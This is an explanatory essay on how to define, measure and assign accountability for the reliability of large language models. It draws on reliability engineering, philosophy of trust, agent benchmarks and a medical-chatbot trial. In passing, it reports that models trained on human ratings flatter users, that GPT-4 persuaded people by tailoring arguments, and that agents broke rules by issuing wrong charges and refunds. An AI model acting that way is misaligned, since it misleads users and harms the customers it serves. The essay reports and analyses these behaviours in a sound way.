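# The social reliability and accountability of large language models

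## What reliability and accountability mean

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. People consult LLMs about illnesses, contracts and refunds. Developers commonly compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A model can do very well on a benchmark and still be of little help to the people who use it. In a trial with members of the public, people who consulted an LLM chose no better than people who did not, although the LLM could name the right illness in nearly every written case.

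The same model can be used in a test and in a consultation, but the two differ in who supplies the facts, who reads the answer, and whether anyone can notice a mistake. If someone is harmed, a patient, unlike an examiner, will also want to know who will explain the error and put it right. Engineers call the first set of concerns reliability, and political scientists call the second accountability.

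### The engineering definition of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system provides the required service without failure, for a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that this definition applies unchanged to LLMs, although measuring their reliability is much harder. The definition leaves the required service, the period or number of uses, and the conditions open, so the resulting probability depends on who specifies them.

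Reliability depends on what service is required. A company may count any reply that closes a complaint as a success, while the customer wanted the correct refund. Zhao points out that a factual answer may have an objective standard, whereas the right tone for an email depends partly on the person sending it. Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure because one often types the kind of request that triggers a fault and the other rarely does. Engineers describe this with an operational profile, a record of how often each kind of request and condition occurs for a given user or organisation.

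Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. Zhao separates a failure from the judgement that one occurred, since the person or program marking the answers can miss errors or reject acceptable replies. Unlike the judge on a benchmark, a patient at home has no answer key and may never learn that the advice was bad.

Some authors use "reliability" to describe only the text a model produces. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) quotes a taxonomy that defines it as "generating correct, truthful and consistent output with proper confidence". A model could meet that definition even if nobody used it. The engineering sense is more useful for thinking about harm because applying it requires naming a user and the conditions of use.

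Even a fully specified reliability claim gives only a probability. A bank can know that its chatbot fails in one of every thousand conversations and still not know what it owes a customer affected by a failure.

### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it means relying on their good will towards us. After a poisoning scare, shoppers may keep buying from the local shop because they have no alternative, and they may count on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep the food safe. They are relying on the shopkeeper, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on the shopkeeper not wanting customers to be harmed. Baier's best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept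 in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were depending on his routine rather than his good will.

A breach of trust is not always a betrayal. If a stranger tells you the wrong time, they have failed to do something you trusted them to do, but it would be absurd to call that a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses this example to correct the many later philosophers who took Baier to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal. The distinction matters here because most of what goes wrong between a company and its customers is a breach of trust that falls short of betrayal.

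People ask for reasons when someone lets them down, but when a kettle breaks they only look for the fault. Baier's account of trust explains most of this difference. In her account, to trust someone is to leave something valuable in their care, usually with some discretion over how to look after it. A person with discretion makes choices and can explain them, and the explanation can change how we judge what they did. A pharmacist who handed over the wrong tablets because the manufacturer had mislabelled the box is less to blame than one who did not look. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Gary Watson to add that holding people responsible is social, because it means taking part in a setting where we demand certain conduct of one another and respond when someone falls short.

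A chatbot blurs the line between tools and people, because talking to it resembles talking to a person, and a user who asks for its reasons will usually get some. Whether or not a machine could ever bear anyone good will, people had discretion over how it was built and used. The provider is the company that develops a model or AI system and makes it available, and the deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it with customers, patients or clients. Both made choices about what the user would encounter, so people can demand reasons from them.

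### Accountability as a relation between actor and forum

Mark Bovens, writing about the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is a person or body such as a customer, a court, a regulator or a professional body.

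Bovens divides the accountability relation into three stages. Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to draft discharge letters, and one letter doubles the dose of a medicine. In the first stage, the hospital tells a health regulator what happened, how staff produce and check the letters, and why they work that way. In the second, debate, the regulator can ask why nobody compared the letter with the prescription, and can reject an inadequate answer. In the third, the regulator passes judgment, and the hospital may face a fine, an order to stop, or a public reprimand. Answerability is the part of accountability that involves giving reasons and responding to questions, so it covers the first two stages.

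Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He requires only the possibility, and he interprets it broadly. For example, ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but still secure redress for the person harmed, such as correction or compensation. Auditors expose waste and leave parliament to act on their findings. A forum may also conclude that the actor behaved well.

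Under Bovens's definition, a company is not yet accountable if it merely publishes an account of an incident on its website, addressed to nobody in particular and at a time of its own choosing. Consulting the public before a launch doesn't count either. Bovens classes that as participation, because an account comes after the fact. He adds that accountability also affects behavior beforehand, because people who expect questions act with them in mind.

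The same hospital shows how accountability differs from four ideas that often stand in for it.

Transparency is openness about information. The hospital could publish the error rate of its letters every month. This would help a regulator, but Bovens does not count it as accountability because no particular forum has to examine the figures. Explainability concerns the system. For example, an engineer might show which line in the patient's record led the model to the wrong dose. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLMs, describes explainability without accountability as "description without judgement". Explainability also leaves out the hospital's own decisions, such as letting letters go out unread.

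Responsibility is broader and vaguer than accountability. It can mean having caused the harm, having had the job of preventing it, or deserving blame for it, and a person can be responsible in all these senses without anyone calling on them to explain. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for, stop or repair harm. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. A party can meet its liability without being accountable. For example, the hospital's insurer might pay the patient on condition that nobody admits anything, leaving the patient with money but no explanation.

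### Why computing strains the relation

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of computing, warned that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it. She later revisited these barriers with Cooper and colleagues for machine learning, the family of methods used to build LLMs.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. In the hospital case, the provider trained the model, a software firm wrote the instructions and connected it to patient records, a manager dropped a second check to save time, and a doctor signed the letter. Each can truthfully say that the error would not have happened without the others. Machine learning has added more contributors, because firms build on models that other firms trained for no particular purpose. Cooper and colleagues note that it is then hard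 to tell whether the maker failed to state the limits of proper use or the buyer ignored them.

The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. In 1996 this was often just an excuse, but it is more plausible for a statistical system, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that developers expect to be right 94% of the time. A patient whose cancer it misses falls within the expected 6%, so the developers can call the miss unavoidable.

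The third excuse is to blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting death, when the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. The cancer program shows how this excuse combines with the previous one. If a patient refuses to accept that her case was a bug, the developers can reply that the system performed exactly to specification. If she then objects to the specification, they can go back to calling her case a single unlucky error. Both replies obscure the fact that people decided 94% was good enough.

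The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software owners hold strong property rights but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the software does. Cooper and colleagues describe two newer forms of this barrier. Firms cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, and they blame users for misusing a product whose proper use was never clear, which Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

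Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do, because people can justly answer only for what they control. The manual for an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes responsibility, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from it. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns while in operation, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's operator did not command it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks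 is unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

He also saw that reliability statistics, however good, would not close it. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum doesn't tell a person in one of the other 3% who is responsible.

The main reply is that the gap often results from institutions' choices. Matthias looks at the single output, which nobody foresaw, but people made earlier decisions about how to design and use the system. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers chose to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers, and somebody decided to use it where no expert could check the result. The people who made those decisions can give reasons for them. Matthias partly concedes the point in his notes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift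 that learns without proper warnings, and that society decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Cooper and colleagues say that Nissenbaum's barriers come from how firms produce software, how institutions adopt it, and the political economy of the industry, and need not be inherent in software itself. Institutions can therefore change these arrangements, for example through strict liability, which obliges the party best placed to prevent a harm to pay for it even if nobody proves fault.

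This reply seems right for most of the harm that LLMs do, with two reservations. Strict liability compensates the victim without proof of fault, so it may not require anyone to explain what happened. And a forum determined to blame somebody may commit the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid, by choosing a person who was nearest the accident but had little control over it, such as the doctor who signed a hundred letters that day.

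### What is different about LLMs

Matthias's lift at least had a narrow purpose. An LLM is general-purpose, so the same model drafts wedding speeches and discharge letters, and no manual could list what it will do in each setting. Deployers and users, rather than the provider, therefore decide much of what the system is for and what would count as failure.

An LLM's errors are also hard to see. As Chaturvedi and colleagues observe, a database with no matching record returns nothing, while an LLM may produce a well-written paragraph. Fluent output that neither the model's sources nor the facts support is known as hallucination. Assistants do hedge and decline to answer, but how an answer sounds is not a reliable sign of whether it has support. The review cites two mathematical results to show that better engineering alone will not eliminate the problem. The first is that a model whose probabilities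 match its training data must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear in the data only once. The second is that every LLM that a computer can run hallucinates on some inputs. Neither result determines how often a particular user will encounter an error, and that frequency can fall considerably.

Providers change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), safety filters and standing instructions after release, and deployers change the documents it draws on. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. Test evidence can go out of date just as quickly. But these updates weaken Matthias's argument in one respect. The machines he described changed by themselves as they learned in use, whereas releasing a new version of a chatbot is a company's decision, made on a known date, and a forum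 can ask about it.

### Why accuracy is too narrow a test

Regulators and companies have mostly treated hallucination as an accuracy problem. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, find this emphasis in guidance from European data protection authorities and in launch announcements from OpenAI and Google. They argue that pursuing accuracy as the main safeguard can leave some harms untouched and make others worse. They call this the accuracy paradox, though they do not oppose accuracy itself.

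"The social reliability and accountability of large language models" sorts the risks into three layers. The first, epistemic instability, concerns the answer and its grounds. A model can assemble correct fragments into a misleading whole, or give a right answer with an invented source, and a user who cannot trace the reasoning cannot tell. The second layer is user misdirection. Even an answer with no false statements can steer someone through what it includes, what it puts first or which product it recommends, and models that learned from human ratings tend to tell people what they want to hear. The third layer is social. If millions of people get the same mainstream answer to a contested question, dissenting views may fade, and people who stop practising a skill may lose the ability to check the model's answers.

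The paradox centres on over-trust. The more often a system is right, the less its users check its answers, and the more damage the remaining errors do. Whether a more accurate system lets more errors through depends on how often it is wrong and what share of its errors users catch. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and wary users catch 95 of them, so 5 get through. A better model gives only 10 wrong answers, but its users have relaxed and catch 4, so 6 get through. If they had caught 6, the better model would have been safer. Greater accuracy backfires only when the share of errors that users miss rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls, which has to be measured in each setting. Li and colleagues make a good case that this can happen but do not show how often it does.

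Li and colleagues' evidence for the other layers is uneven. On misdirection, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, tailored its arguments to the individual and was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases. This is strong evidence that models can change opinions, but it does not show that raising accuracy was the cause. On social effects, they cite a comparison of 21 models that found measurable political leanings, but the convergence of users' own beliefs is still only a prediction. They also rely on the view that LLMs are word predictors that cannot really reason, which is hard to reconcile with what models now do. Their argument about over-trust does not depend on that view, and it becomes more pressing as models improve.

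Li and colleagues extend the term "hallucination" to flattery and oversimplification. It is clearer to use the term only for unsupported output, because flattery needs a different remedy. Checking sources can expose an invented reference, but it will not reveal that a chatbot agreed with its user too readily.

### Social reliability

The term "social reliability" has no settled definition. Here it means the degree to which people and institutions are justified in relying on a system, given how they use, check and correct it, and who answers for it.

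The word "justified" separates social reliability from popularity, because people may rely heavily on a system that does not deserve it. It also means that social reliability can change while the model stays the same. Patients have better grounds for relying on the hospital's letters while a pharmacist compares each one with the prescription than they do after the hospital cuts the pharmacist's post. Accountability also strengthens these grounds, because an actor who expects questions has a motive to take care, and a person who can obtain a correction or compensation risks less by relying. But accountability cannot undo an overdose or make it reasonable to depend on a system that fails most of the time.

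Social reliability has to be judged case by case because, unlike the engineering measure, it has no unit and no test can measure it. The same questions apply to each case. Who relied on the system, and for what? Did the failure lie in the model's output, in how someone used it, or in a check that should have caught the error? Who had to answer for the failure, and to which forum? What remedy followed for the person harmed and for whoever would rely on the system next?

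## Measuring reliability for a particular user

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail its users, which is one part of social reliability. Zhao proposes that assessors estimate this for specified users and conditions of use rather than for a model in general. The proposal starts from the common experience that one person gets steady help from a highly ranked model while another gets errors, needless refusals and inconsistent advice from the same model. A new user cannot tell from the ranking which to expect.

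### Finding faults and accepting a system

In debug testing, testers choose hard or suspicious cases to find faults that developers can remove. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes wrong, whereas an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner can drive. The number of stalls in a lesson on hill starts is a poor guide to how often the learner will stall in everyday driving.

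The number of faults in a program is an equally poor guide to how often it fails. In E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years, on average. Zhao calculates that a hundred such faults together cause 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years adds 0.2. Removing that one fault therefore prevents ten times as many failures as removing the other hundred. A company could fix many bugs and barely reduce the failures its customers experience.

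Many benchmarks resemble debug tests, because their makers pick difficult questions that expose weaknesses. If a model scores 90%, it got 90% of those questions right under the benchmark's scoring rule. This implies a 10% failure rate in use only if the questions match the user's requests in kind and proportion, and the scoring rule and the user count the same things as failures.

The mix of tasks a user brings can greatly affect how reliable a model is for them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used two reading-comprehension tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Changing only the assumed mix of the two kinds of task substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. The paper chose these mixes as illustrations and did not measure what users ask.

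Benchmark results can still contribute to a reliability estimate. Testers can include hard cases more often than they occur in use, then weight each result by how often that kind of request occurs. But weighting cannot account for kinds of requests that nobody tested.

### The failure probability

Zhao begins with a formula for systems that act only when something calls on them, such as the software that shuts down an industrial plant in an emergency:

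PFD = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x))

Here x is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to act, and f(x) is the system's response. P(x) is the probability that the next demand will be x, and these probabilities together are the operational profile. O is the oracle, the procedure for judging responses, and its value is 1 for a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. Σ means that we add up the products for all possible demands. The result, PFD, is the probability of dangerous failure on demand. Since O is always 1 or 0, PFD is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails dangerously.

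This version assumes that the system always responds to the same demand in the same way. An LLM may handle a request well in one session and badly in the next, so a failure rate has to replace the 1 or 0. We can also group similar requests into task types:

p = Σ w · q

For each task type, w is its share of the user's requests and q is the probability that the model fails on a request of that type. The probability that the model fails on the user's next request, p, is the sum of w × q over all task types.

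Take an invented example in which an office manager and a tax adviser use the same model.

| Task type | Model's failure rate (q) | Office manager's share (w) | Manager's failures (w · q) | Tax adviser's share (w) | Adviser's failures (w · q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting emails | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Summarising documents | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 30% | 0.60% |
| Answering tax questions | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 50% | 10.00% |
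| All requests | | 100% | 0.47% | 100% | 10.62% |

The manager sees a failure about once in 213 requests, and the adviser about once in nine. A benchmark with equal numbers of each task would give a failure rate of 7.4%, which doesn't match either user's rate.

The same p also determines the chance of completing several tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, the chance for n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over ten tasks, the manager has a 95% chance of seeing no failure, and the adviser has a 33% chance.

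### What a limited number of tests can support

In practice, testers have to estimate the true failure rates in the table from a limited number of trials, so a run of successes may be luck.

If each test is an independent draw from the user's profile and fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make n straight successes even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

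Three hundred tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The confidence level means that assessors who used this method repeatedly would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

A good system can easily miss such a target. The model's true failure rate for the office manager is 0.47%, less than half the 1% limit, yet the model would get through 300 tests without a failure only about one time in four. Testers can allow a few failures, but they then need more tests to support the same limit.

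### What goes wrong with LLMs

The 3/n bound depends on independent tests, a sample that matches real use, a judge who makes no mistakes and a system that doesn't change. Engineers have struggled to meet each of these conditions before, but Zhao argues that in LLM services the difficulties tend to occur together.

If a chatbot misreads a customer's contract in its first reply, the next ten replies may all rest on the misreading. Suppose testers collect 2,000 correct replies from 100 conversations of 20 replies each. If the replies are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If each conversation goes entirely well or entirely badly, the testers have only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes long conversations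 and agents that carry information from one step to the next.

An LLM's reliability also depends on wording. It may answer one version of a question correctly and another wrongly, whereas a calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. This was an extreme result, and it does not show how often people use the formats that do badly. Zhao therefore wants assessors to estimate how often users phrase a request in each way, as well as how often they make it. Two people with the same mix of tasks could have different failure rates, for instance because one writes in a second language.

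Marking is another source of error. Human raters disagree, and LLMs that act as judges can favour longer answers or answers they wrote themselves. These errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the LLM's failures on the office manager's tasks but wrongly marks 1% of the good answers as failures. It would report a failure rate of about 1.4%, three times the true rate, and most of the reported failures would be good answers.

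Updates can make any of this evidence outdated. Zhao asks assessors to record separately whether the service, its users' requests or the marking has changed, because a changed service calls for new tests, changed requests for a new profile, and changed marking for a fresh check on the judge.

### A billing assistant as an example

Zhao illustrates the proposal with an imaginary customer-support service. An LLM reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It answers billing questions and can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept a version of the service only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that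 a dispute is settled when it is not.

In the example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8%, which is under the limit, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. It also does not prove that the service is too unreliable. If the conversations were independent, 13 serious failures in 720 would produce roughly these figures. The same failure rate in about 1,500 conversations would lower the upper bound to just below 2.5%.

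To make such figures dependable, Zhao sets out a research plan in six parts:

1. Specify the claim, including who the users are, where a conversation begins and ends, and whether an abandoned chat counts as a failure. Two independent teams should be able to read the specification and set up the same assessment.
2. Build an operational profile from records of what customers ask, with extra sampling of rare but serious requests, and update it as their habits change.
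3. Have experts mark a sample of conversations, so that assessors can estimate the errors of the cheaper automatic judge that marks the rest. Agreement among judges is not enough, because they may share a bias.
4. Find out how customers really phrase each request, and check that the variations used in testing still ask for the same thing.
5. Model the links between conversations, such as a single billing incident that prompts many similar complaints.
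6. Combine the results into an upper bound, and set a review date and a list of changes that would require a new assessment.

Parts of this plan rest on established statistical methods, but Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated it as a whole. Validation would mean checking the predictions against failures in later use. In some cases the data will be too sparse or too selective to show whether a reliability claim holds. Zhao proposes that assessors then report a cautious bound or say that the claim is unsupported. A low failure rate in ordinary use also does not show that a system is secure, because an attacker can choose inputs that make it fail.

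### Measuring the reliability of agents

Zhao leaves AI agents for later work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet apply to agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, so it has no fixed operational profile. The software around it also keeps changing.

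The Princeton University team instead used twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs produce the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often the agent breaks rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are. The overall score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

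Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tool calls fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

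Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, yet some lost accuracy when the instructions were only reworded, especially on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

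Recent models have also become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they got wrong. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives the OpenAI model a score of 0.57 for ranking its successes above its failures on the airline tasks, where guessing would score 0.5.

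An agent can fail most of its tasks and still score well on these measures, because none of them is a failure rate. For each task, outcome consistency is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, but so do five failures, because the result is the same every time. Three successes in five score 0.04. Robustness compares an agent with its own normal accuracy. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that 2024 Anthropic model scores 0.98 for robustness on the airline tasks while solving only 20.5% of them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with the same overall reliability, 0.82, although one solves 25.7% of the tasks and the other 76.2%, so a person who had to depend on them would not find them equally reliable.

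Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most models already scored near the maximum on it, so the overall score had limited room to rise. Newer agents are more accurate, so their users will still meet fewer failures on tasks like these.

The metrics capture how predictable a system's failures are, which Zhao's probability leaves out. A deployer needs to know this as well as how often the system fails. Two agents may each fail on 10% of requests, one always on the same recognisable kind and the other at random. A company can send the first agent's difficult cases to a person, but it can't do the same for the second because it can't tell in advance which requests will fail.

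The disagreement over definitions is smaller than it appears. A billing assistant that works from fixed documents and cannot take actions has a limited job, so its owner can define failure and record what customers ask. An agent that can take actions and use the open web has no such limits, and for now the doubts of Rabanser and colleagues seem justified for agents of this kind. They present their metrics as a first step towards formal measures, not a replacement for them. Their results also support testing an agent on the work it will do. Princeton's *Key Findings* page notes that an agent that is reliable on open-ended tasks may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

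Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that the pattern of failures would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. They put the necessary level at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure.

### Is it practicable to assess every user?

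One objection is that nobody can run thousands of tests for each of the hundreds of millions of people who use LLMs. Another is that requests are private, and a detailed operational profile records what someone asks about.

However, much of the testing does not need to be repeated. In the invented example, the same tests on emails, summaries and tax questions can be used for both the manager and the adviser, and only the weights differ. This works as long as the failure rate within each task type is about the same for both people, but differences in language or phrasing may make these rates differ. Zhao also does not require a separate assessment for each person. The users in the billing example are a population of customers, and the company already has records of their disputes.

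Sparse data are a harder problem, which statisticians can partly address by borrowing evidence from related tasks. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues lets results on Python programming inform the estimate for C++, while treating law as a separate domain. The profile can also be uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) starts from a usage log or a profile that the user declares, and works with a range of possible profiles. Its statistical model gives wide ranges for short logs. With a common setting, one tax question among 20 logged requests gives tax questions a share of 4.5% to 13.6%, while 100 among 2,000 gives 5.0% to 5.1%.

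These replies work for groups with shared needs and an organisation that can do the measuring. They are much less useful to a person at home with an unusual question, who has no log, no assessor and perhaps no way to recognise a wrong answer. An assessment could give that person, at most, a cautious bound on reliability for people in a similar position. The task of measuring reliability therefore falls mainly to deployers, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise advise them to build evaluations around their own context and data.

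### The choices behind the numbers

Calculating the probability of failure requires first deciding what counts as failure. *Software Reliability Theory* leaves this decision to the user, defining a failure as the point when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. This definition misses cases where a customer believes an LLM's wrong answer. But if the company decides, it can choose a convenient definition. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 20 end in wrong advice and another 80 end because the customer gives up. The failure rate is 2% or 10%, depending on whether giving up counts. Standards bodies may eventually settle some of these questions. In a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers at Princeton complained that current benchmark evaluations focus almost exclusively on accuracy, and offered their own framework for measuring reliability.

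Sampling requests from all customers together can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If the billing assistant seriously mishandles 1% of disputes from 95% of customers and 20% from the remaining 5%, who write in a language it handles badly, the average failure rate is 1.95%, which is under the 2.5% limit. Usage logs may also underrepresent the smaller group, since people tend to stop using a service that keeps failing them. Setting a separate limit for each group would expose the problem but require more testing.

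Somebody must also accept the risk that remains. If the company handles 100,000 disputes a year, a failure rate just under the 2.5% limit means nearly 2,500 serious failures. The company saves on staff, while customers bear any errors they cannot get corrected. Zhao describes the 2.5% as hypothetical and does not say who should set such a figure. The plan includes a written record of the users, the version, the failure criteria, the evidence and the limit, which would give a regulator or a court something definite to question, but the company would not be required to show it to them.

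## A medical chatbot tested with members of the public

Many people now consult chatbots at home about worrying symptoms, with no usage log and no assessor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A mistake at that point can lead a sick person to stay at home, where no professional will notice the error.

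Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this kind of use in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

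The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

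Participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The course of action was correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The answer about conditions was correct if any condition named was in the answer key, even if slightly misspelled. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, which limited how much they could benefit from being allowed several answers.

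The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

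### Where the right answers went missing

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of direct tests and in 65.7% of conversations with participants. Participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, an upper bound that Bean and colleagues give for all three chatbot groups. The rate was therefore about 29 percentage points lower in conversations than in direct tests, and it fell by at least 31 more between the conversation and the final answer. These are net figures, since some participants may have thought of a relevant condition themselves.

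To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario described stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

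The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the patient's problem. Another gave a participant part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling the Australian emergency line. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant provided more detail.

Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages and got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the model told one participant that they might have a migraine or tension headache and suggested a dark room and painkillers, and told the other to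 go to the emergency room.

Sudden onset is an important clue, so some difference between the replies was reasonable. But the first message already contained two other warning signs, and a doctor who heard them would have asked how the headache began. People consult a medical adviser partly because they don't know which words matter, so the participant shouldn't be blamed for leaving one out. Bean told the newspaper that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

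The second loss happened after the model had made a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Two participants seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one explained that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

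The participants were not ill but were paid £2.25 each to imagine symptoms from a written description. A frightened person in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The scenarios also covered mostly familiar conditions, for which a web search works well. A chatbot might be more useful to someone with a rare disease.

### Why other tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

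An exam question supplies the relevant facts in clinical language and a set of answers to choose from, so it tests neither of the steps at which participants lost the right answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap. Someone has already turned a vague or mistaken worry into a problem that a clinician could work on, so the score does not measure whether the model could have done that.

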